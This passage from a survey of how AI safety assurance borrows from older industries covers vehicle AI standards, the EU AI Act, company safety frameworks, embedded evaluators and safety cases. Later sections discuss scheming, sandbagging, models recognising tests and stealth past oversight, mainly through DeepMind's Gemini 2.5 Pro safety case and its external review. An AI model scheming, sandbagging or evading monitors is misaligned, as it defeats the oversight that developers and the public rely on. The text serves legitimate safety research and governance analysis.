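In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, which engineers use alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while ISO 26262 still covers faults in the electronics around it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what engineers should use to write an AI model's safety requirements, including a definition of the inputs it may receive and any weaknesses that appear once cars are in use.

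*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI component. The existing standards do not provide that conversion for cars that drive themselves part of the time and hand control back to a driver when necessary. SMIRK has a similar gap. The team took its 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in simulation, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of deaths.

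For other industries, ISO and the IEC published a technical report in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which offers advice but sets no requirements. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains that engineers first classify an AI system by its role. At level A1, the AI is part of a safety system and makes decisions automatically, as a pedestrian detector does when it triggers the brakes. At level D, the AI is separated from the safety function well enough that it can't interfere. Once they have classified the system, engineers consider whether existing functional safety standards can be applied to that type of AI.

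The hydrogen project chose level D. Its AI predicts where leaking gas will spread and shows the prediction to the plant's operators, while a conventional shutdown system works independently. A successor to the report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft in October 2026, so engineers who wanted to put AI inside the shutdown system had guidance but no finished standard.

### Changing a model after approval

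A company could retrain SMIRK with images of road workers, but the result would be a different detector, and the old test results might no longer apply. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

The FDA has a less burdensome arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, American law has let a manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its application. The plan describes each change, how the company will test it and what risks it could create. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, it could retrain its scan-reading software to work with another make of scanner, but it couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing a different disease.

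The US Department of Defense faces the same problem with military systems. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose basing confidence in a system on continued monitoring and repeated checks, because both the model and its surroundings can change. Their framework lets developers choose the risk assessment methods but requires a plan for maintaining assurance throughout the system's life.

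The FDA's arrangement provides a firmer check, because an outside regulator approves the limits on changes before the company makes any. American car makers certify their own vehicles and do not normally need advance approval to send new driving software to cars already on the road.

### Surrounding the learned part with a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that better training and testing can make a neural network trustworthy enough for the most dangerous jobs. Testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates even for ordinary software, but engineers can also examine how ordinary software is designed. If they are 95% confident that a program has no faults, a period of operation without failures justifies expecting another failure-free period about ten times as long. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to be that confident in it.

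Their solution is to rely on the network as little as possible. A simpler component, the guard, checks what the network is about to do and overrides it if necessary. Suppose an AI flies a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can assure this guard by established methods, regardless of how well the AI flies.

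This works because engineers can define the safe state, detect a departure from it without using AI, and restore it in time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) uses similar reasoning to fit a monitor into an ISO 26262 safety case. The monitor compares the AI's behaviour with formal rules and puts the system in a safe state if the AI breaks them, but someone still has to write rules that cover the danger.

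A pedestrian detector doesn't meet the second condition. Given the pedestrians' positions, a guard could easily check whether the car is about to hit one, but finding those positions is the task that needed machine learning. SMIRK's safety cage is also a neural network, so it has the same weakness as the part it checks.

A car maker could use a simpler guard that brakes for any large object ahead. Such a guard would miss other kinds of accident, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of American crashes into 37 categories. The guard might also brake so often that the main system would have to drive oddly to avoid triggering it. Another option is a second AI detector with a different design and training data. This would probably help, but nobody can feasibly show that the two detectors would fail independently.

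Sometimes engineers can change the job so that a guard becomes possible. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians in traffic. The track makes the bus safer but less useful, because the bus can go only where the track goes.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby say they prefer "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They accept that engineers need both when a guard has to use AI, and they welcome careful training as good practice. Their argument is strongest for machines like the drone, but for cars it mainly explains why the problem is so hard.

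### Evidence from the road

Two accidents show how these methods can fall short. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never predicted her path correctly. Tests on single images would not have revealed this. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, which removed a possible safeguard.

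In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her several yards. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a safe state after a collision, but here it injured her further. Cruise lost its permission to operate driverless cars in the city, partly because of how it responded to the accident.

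Later results are much better. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, using crash reports the company must file with the government. The difference is large enough to be good evidence that its cars injure fewer pedestrians where they operate.

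The distance driven is still too short to show whether driverless cars have fewer fatal accidents. Americans have slightly more than 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. By the 3 / *r* rule, driverless cars would have to drive up to 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they do better. Waymo's comparison does not show how much any standard contributed either, because the company also chose its cities carefully, mapped them in detail and used expensive sensors.

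Even a fleet with a good safety record can behave dangerously in some situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 taxis because some had driven past stopped school buses. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of hazard, in which no part has failed. The problem was discovered while the taxis were in service.

### What carried over from the older standards

The new methods change the evidence that engineers collect, but they keep the older standards' assumptions that someone has stated what the system is for and where it will work, and that one organisation is responsible for the finished product. AMLAS can't begin without a description of the operating environment, and Kapusta and colleagues limit their main safety claim to a system "operating within its defined scope".

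McDermid and colleagues use a humanoid robot to show that the same machine needs different safety cases in different places. In a care home, its designers have to limit the force it can use on frail people who may move unexpectedly. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to turn off its autonomy before maintenance workers come near. Whoever installs the robot has to know which safety case applies.

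Narrow AI usually fits this arrangement. A car maker can decide that a detector is for finding pedestrians on certain roads, test it there and take responsibility for the car. The arrangement is already harder to apply when a car maker installs a large language model, which another company has trained for many purposes. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for this case. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on whether a model's behaviour matches human values, and one of the remedies it suggests has yet to be tested in a safety-critical setting.

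## AI companies and legislators borrow for general-purpose models (2021 to 2026)

European legislators ran into a similar problem when they tried to regulate AI as a product. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which brings AI under the product-safety system that the European Union (EU) applies to lifts, toys and machinery. In this system the law sets goals, and committees of engineers write standards for meeting them. Regulators presume that a manufacturer that follows the standards has complied with the law. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU.

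### A law that needed a purpose

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose, the use that the provider (usually the system's developer) describes in its instructions and advertising. The draft banned a few uses, listed others as high-risk and left most alone.

Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the provider of a program that ranks job applicants has to look for risks, check the training data, keep records and make sure a person can overrule the program. For most uses on the list, the provider judges for itself whether it has complied. If the AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside inspection, such as a lift, that inspection covers the AI too.

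A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in this sense, because the same model can rank applicants, translate contracts or write poems. Under the draft, a company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have been responsible for training data it had never seen. Legislators were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The Act became law in August 2024.

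The added chapter regulates the model itself, regardless of its use. Every provider must document its model for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for severe dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate the operations by multiplying six by the number of adjustable values in the model and the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 200 billion values, trained on 10 trillion fragments, needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The amount of computation is easy to calculate but only loosely related to the harm a model could do. The Commission can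 therefore also designate models below the threshold, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out these duties. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a frontier safety framework, which sets out a company's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). AI companies had invented these frameworks for their own use, so legislators were borrowing from the industry they were regulating.

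The product-safety part of the law is behind schedule. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In May 2026, legislators agreed to postpone the law's deadlines. The duties for uses such as hiring would start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

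The delay is partly due to the subject being hard to quantify. A lift standard can limit the force of a closing door to 150 newtons, but nobody has an equivalent number for treating job applicants fairly. The request to CEN and CENELEC didn't cover general-purpose models, so providers of those models rely on the Code. The providers' duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to know whether any of this prevents harm.

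### Biosafety levels for AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories.

Two US government health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, first published the four biosafety levels as joint guidance in 1984. For each level, the guidance describes the building, the equipment and the working habits. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 is for germs such as *Salmonella*. At level 3, which is used for tuberculosis, air flows into the laboratory and staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors. At level 4, staff working with Ebola typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

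Anthropic's first level covered systems with no serious risk, such as a chess program, and its second covered the chatbots of 2023. The third covered models that could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each level called for protection against theft of the model and misuse by customers. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, but left the fourth level to be defined later.

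| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a level | Laboratory work with a particular organism | A model, according to what tests suggest it can do |
| Who wrote the levels | Government health agencies | Anthropic |
| Who chooses the level | The institution, following government guidance and often with a committee that includes outsiders | Anthropic's executives |
| Who inspects | Government inspectors, for work with listed dangerous organisms | Reviewers whom Anthropic invites |
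| Who can stop the work | The institution, or the government for listed organisms | Anthropic, unless a law gives a regulator that power |

Biosafety levels are enforced less strictly than their reputation suggests. Government inspectors visit laboratories that hold listed organisms such as Ebola, but many other laboratories are overseen mainly by their own institutions and funders. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Even so, a laboratory can't change the national guidance when it finds a level's requirements inconvenient.

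The purpose of the levels also changed when Anthropic borrowed them. Biosafety levels keep an organism inside a building, and Anthropic's protections against model theft closely resemble this. But Anthropic also sells access to its models, so it had to devise safeguards against misuse, for which biosafety offered no precedent. Biologists also usually know from past infections what an organism does to people, whereas Anthropic has to infer a new model's abilities from tests.

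The levels influenced at least one decision. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third-level safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, however, it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were not ready. The new policy, version 3, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that it could not meet the highest requirements by itself, and that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

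Google DeepMind borrowed less from biology. Its framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk without extra safeguards. The 2024 version covered models that could spread copies of themselves, help make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or greatly speed up AI research. Version 3, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation. It also calls for a safety case before the release of a model that reaches certain levels.

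McDermid and colleagues tried to translate the 2024 levels into the language of older industries. The nearest match they found was a "particular risk", aviation's term for one event with far-reaching consequences, such as an engine that bursts and cuts the fuel, power and hydraulic lines. They found that the levels were neither hazards nor failure modes. The ability to speed up AI research resembles a common cause, since it could lead to all the other dangers. But a safety engineer can't judge a model's ability to acquire computers and run more copies of itself without knowing what someone will use it for, since the model might use the computers to look for signs of cancer.

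### Twelve frameworks measured against older industries

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the 12 frameworks available by late 2025. Their standard came from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI.

That proposal has four parts: a company should look for risks (including ones nobody has thought of), decide how much risk it will accept, choose safeguards, and make someone responsible for checking the work. The second part relies on paired thresholds. For example, if a model helps novices complete more than a set share of the steps towards a weapon, its filters must block a set share of dangerous requests. The company has to show why blocking that share keeps the risk acceptable once a model reaches the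 first threshold.

The researchers turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria and scored each of the twelve frameworks on them, supporting all 780 judgements with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve answers to each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from copying the best answers |
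|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on finding unknown risks, because they concentrated on a fixed list of risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Plans to keep control of a model that acts against its developers' wishes mostly described research still to be done.

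There are reasons to treat these scores with some caution. One of the assessors, Siméon Campos, also led the proposal that supplied the criteria, so the companies did badly against criteria they had not agreed to. The scores measure what a company promises in writing, so a careful company whose document has little detail would score badly. The researchers did not score any airline or nuclear operator, so nobody knows what a good score would be in an older industry. The assessment also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

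Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in a young field. This is plausible for risk analysis, where even the companies' best answers combined reach only 39%. It's a weaker excuse for governance, because banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and an AI company could appoint both without any new science. Yet the median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

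Vague promises matter more now that laws refer to them. Under a 2025 California law, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will", because a company doesn't violate its framework by skipping a step it only said it may consider.

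### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, citing the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do so. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes Amodei's proposal and rejects the comparison with bank supervisors.

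Evaluators wanted this partly because they had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider testing the model can't see, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

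That October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

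OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It takes no payment, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

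American bank examiners work under quite different terms.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for being there | Law | Anthropic's consent | A six-week agreement |
| Access | All the bank's affairs, including the right to question officers under oath | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
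| Power over the company | The examiner's agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | None | None |
| Publication | Findings stay confidential, but the agency publishes most formal orders | Its own report, with the redactions Anthropic requires | Its own report, subject to redaction and with no results on internal-only models |

The evaluators are freer than bank examiners to publish their findings. An examiner's report on a bank is secret, and even the bank may not publish it. That secrecy is tolerable because the agency reading the report can act on it. METR's only power is to inform other people, so a redaction takes away part of that power.

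In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal and did so. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it supports.

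A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic declined, and on 4 December the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked again. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that some material may be too sensitive to publish but argues that a committee could read it in confidence. A bank could not refuse its regulator on such grounds. Legislators have the power to act on the evidence, but only people without that power have seen it.

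Gyges objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It also acknowledged in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. Still, in its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

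OpenAI's terms have drawn more criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, though it praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes the pilot. It quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

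Bank supervision has failed too. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had the access and legal powers that METR lacks, but had been slow to use them. An AI company that copied bank supervision in full would still need examiners who were willing to force changes.

When Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture for similar embedded evaluation work in September, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Such standards would also need to address Accenture's conflict of interest, since it earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

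### Why organisations borrow

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Governments and powerful customers demand certain practices, managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that seem successful, and professionals take the habits of their training from one employer to the next. John Meyer and Brian Rowan had argued in 1977 that a practice can make an organisation look legitimate even if it hardly affects the daily work. Borrowing a practice can also save effort.

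The wish to save effort explains the AI Act's first design well. The EU already had a legal template, standards committees and market inspectors, and the Commission could extend them to AI. Car makers had similar reasons to start from IEC 61508. Saving effort does not explain the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, where the template did not fit and legislators had to find another source.

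The company frameworks look more like imitation followed by pressure. Anthropic published first, OpenAI followed three months later, and DeepMind did so in May 2024. Nobody knew how to manage these risks at the time. Most of the other companies published after the Seoul pledge. Embedded evaluators spread even faster, with Altman promising them within days of Amodei. Their companies also signed a White House accord that year, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so it is hard to separate imitation from government pressure here.

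If companies borrowed only to look legitimate, they would adopt the visible parts of a practice and leave themselves free to ignore it. The missing risk officers, the phrases that leave decisions open, and OpenAI's use of the word "embedded" for evaluators with limited access all fit this prediction. Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 does not, because the company accepted burdensome safeguards for a model that might not have needed them. A company's motive also doesn't determine whether a practice works. British oil companies wrote safety cases because the law required it, and an AI company that admits evaluators to improve its reputation may still learn something unwelcome from them.

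Organisations can also compare several sources before choosing one. In 2025 Microsoft published a study of how eight other fields test their products and systems. It consulted specialists in areas including aviation, medicines, nuclear power, genome editing and cybersecurity. Aviation and medicine require strict tests before a product is used, which gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to change. Cybersecurity relies more on finding and fixing problems in systems already in use, because the threats keep changing. The specialists agreed that early choices about testing are hard to undo later.

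This is a better way to borrow than starting with one attractive analogy, because it shows the disadvantages of each model. But the study compared how the fields are organised and did not measure which approach prevented the most harm. Microsoft, which sells AI, also stands to gain from flexible rules. Its warning about early choices is still sound, as the AI Act shows. The Commission based the law on intended purpose 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators kept that basis for everything except models that had no intended purpose.

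## Safety cases and hazard analysis are tried on general-purpose models (2023 to 2026)

A company can follow its own frontier safety framework without explaining why a particular model is safe enough to use. Older industries give that explanation in a safety case, and they use methods such as HAZOP and STPA to find the dangers it has to cover. Researchers began proposing such methods for advanced AI around 2023, and by 2025 they were trying them.

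### The reason for borrowing safety cases

Two papers from 2024 shaped most of the later work. Joshua Clymer and colleagues introduced the safety case as a method that six British industries already used to present evidence. Marie Buhl and colleagues pointed to its use in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles, but added that it was still unclear what a safety case for a frontier model would look like. Feakins and colleagues quote both passages and note that each group justified borrowing the method by citing its use in other industries.

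That justification was weaker than it sounded, because Clymer and colleagues took their list of six industries from a study by Sujan and colleagues, which had found no good evidence that safety cases improve regulation.

The use of safety cases for AI spread quickly. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made them a research programme in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their frameworks. Researchers at the institute wrote templates for particular dangers, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks. Most of these templates sketched how a company might argue that a model was safe, but did not apply the argument to a real model.

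### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It dealt with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't want. It is very hard to prove that a model has no such aims, so the team used what researchers call an inability argument, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had them.

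The team concentrated on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to do something harmful without the people in charge noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is checking its work. The argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and at least basic situational awareness.
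2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both statements are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. Because the first branch requires both abilities, DeepMind only had to show that the model lacked one of them.

For the first branch, the team argued that the model would need situational awareness, citing other researchers, and stealth, comparing it with human employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those few people.

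The evidence for the second branch came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The team found no worrying level of either ability.

If a model would need two abilities to cause harm, the requirement works like two safeguards. Suppose an assessor thinks that, despite the test results, there is a 10% chance that the model has dangerous stealth and a 10% chance that it has situational awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But a model might do badly on purpose in all the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be a common-cause failure, because it would make both results wrong, and the chance that the model has both abilities could then be close to 10%.

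### Six outside reviewers

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April 2026. Six reviewers had each spent about a day a week for three months assessing DeepMind's argument. They used Assurance 2.0 and tried to show that the system was unsafe, an approach Leveson had recommended for countering confirmation bias.

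The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, publishing its tests and admitting some weaknesses. Their first difficulty was working out exactly what the company had claimed.

| What DeepMind left unclear | Why it mattered |
|---|---|
| Whether it had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model | A release decision needs stronger support than a research example |
| What counts as severe harm | Nobody can check a claim about severe harm without a threshold |
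| Whether the "model" included memory, tools and monitoring software | Memory and tools can supply knowledge and abilities that a model lacks in a test |
| Whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google | Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail |
| What would end the case's validity, which DeepMind put at about four months | Developers were working to improve planning and other useful skills that also help a model to scheme |

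A traditional safety case would settle these points at the start, as the solvent tank's did. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe, so the reviewers chose their own threshold. They counted an incident as severe if it caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also borrowed the three factors that car makers use to set an ASIL. Severity was high by definition, and exposure could be high if people throughout Google used the model. Controllability was uncertain, because a scheming model might evade the people overseeing it. The reviewers concluded that the case needed very strong evidence, but DeepMind had not explained how much would be enough.

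Their most concrete objection was to the comparison with human employees. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary checks and reached a system that could do great damage, without anyone at the company having to hide anything.

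Only CrowdStrike is a full counter-example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and CrowdStrike's employees did. A defender of DeepMind might object that both incidents were accidents, while the safety case was about scheming, but a misaligned model that could make a single change like CrowdStrike's might not need exceptional stealth.

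The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. An AI works faster than a person and can produce more than anyone has time to check. Many copies of an AI may also make the same mistake at once, whereas employees differ from one another.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the skills DeepMind had tested, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked those abilities in real use. DeepMind had tested the model without all the software it would be used with, and had not ruled out sandbagging. It had also relied entirely on tests of the finished product. In aviation and nuclear power, assessors also examine how a company designs its products and manages its staff.

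The reviewers saw only what DeepMind had published, so some of the documents they found missing may exist. DeepMind did clarify its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. The reviewers also judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the team's conclusion that the method worked well is not independent. The review shows only that the published argument fell short of showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, not that the model was dangerous.

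Time is also a practical obstacle, because a three-month review would use up most of the four months for which DeepMind expected its argument to hold. The reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, and thought that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information.

### The critique from York

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, had published a broader criticism in March 2026. In their account, the argument for borrowing is that AI companies should use safety cases because safety-critical industries use them and techniques from those industries can help with frontier AI. The argument works only if the AI version keeps the techniques. If researchers borrow little more than the name, the experience of nuclear power gives no reason to trust the result.

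A major change in applying safety cases to general-purpose models was their timing. A traditional safety case accompanies a project from early design to decommissioning, as at nuclear sites. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model, and most later researchers did the same. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft. Engineers test how an aircraft copes with hitting a bird, but the argument that it is safe also depends on the choices they made while designing it.

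One example concerns a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Its developer cannot remove every relevant text from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds further safeguards, and a named person has to accept the remaining risk. The safety case records why each step was necessary, whereas tests of the finished model would show only how often it refused.

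Feakins and colleagues also criticise the way AI researchers build their arguments. In one template, test results directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those tests are enough. Another proposal would give the first stage of training its own safety case, which makes it harder to see how decisions at one stage affect the next. The same proposal implies that arguments about a company's safety culture suit only less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues think culture matters more as systems become more capable.

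The critique fits DeepMind's safety case well, and the six reviewers separately objected that the case covered only the product. But the contrast with older industries is slightly overstated, because British rules also required safety cases for existing oil platforms, military aircraft and blocks of flats, whose owners could no longer influence the original design. The Nimrod safety case was one of these, and its failure supports the warning about writing a case after the fact. Even if AI companies copied the traditional method faithfully, it would still have little evidence behind it.

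### Evidence before argument

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI needs a different kind of safety case because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They propose templates that a developer fills in and revises as tests reveal more about the model. If a task has no agreed right answer, the developer can argue that the AI does no worse than the people or software it replaces. They illustrate the method with a system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

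This partly answers the York critique, because the safety case would keep changing after release. The comparison with existing practice is less reassuring, because perhaps nobody has checked whether that practice was safe.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason less well, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites another of his arguments, that companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence because securing a model and dealing with scheming are so hard. If so, a company required to produce a safety case might write a persuasive document about a model it did not understand.

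Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers working on a proper safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development. They recognise Greenblatt's worry as an old one in their field, where "paper safety" means a safety case that merely approves a decision already made. They think Greenblatt has found a fault in the AI version of safety cases, not in the original, but the Nimrod case shows that the original can have the same fault.

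Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks outside evaluators should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding inventive ways to test them, rather than trying to prove or disprove the claims in a safety case.

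Cotra also wants them to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then try the same precautions, and scientists who do not profit from faster development could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators had done their job well.

DeepMind's reviewers spent much of their time working out what the company had meant, which supports Cotra's complaint. But the structured argument also helped them, because DeepMind had stated its premise about human employees and they could look for a counter-example, which they found. Someone has to reason from the evidence to a decision about whether to release a model, and outsiders can check that reasoning only if it is written down.

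### STPA inside an AI company

A safety case or a report can cover only the dangers someone has found. Mylius observes that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to find them, but no systematic method. Heidy Khlaaf had suggested the hazard analysis method STPA in 2023, and Mylius tried it on a scenario from an earlier paper.

In one scenario, an AI company lets a model write code and run experiments on the company's own computers, and wants to prevent the model from stealing confidential code. An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) traces the commands and information that pass between the model, the software around it and the company's staff. This doesn't require understanding the model's inner workings, which nobody fully understands.

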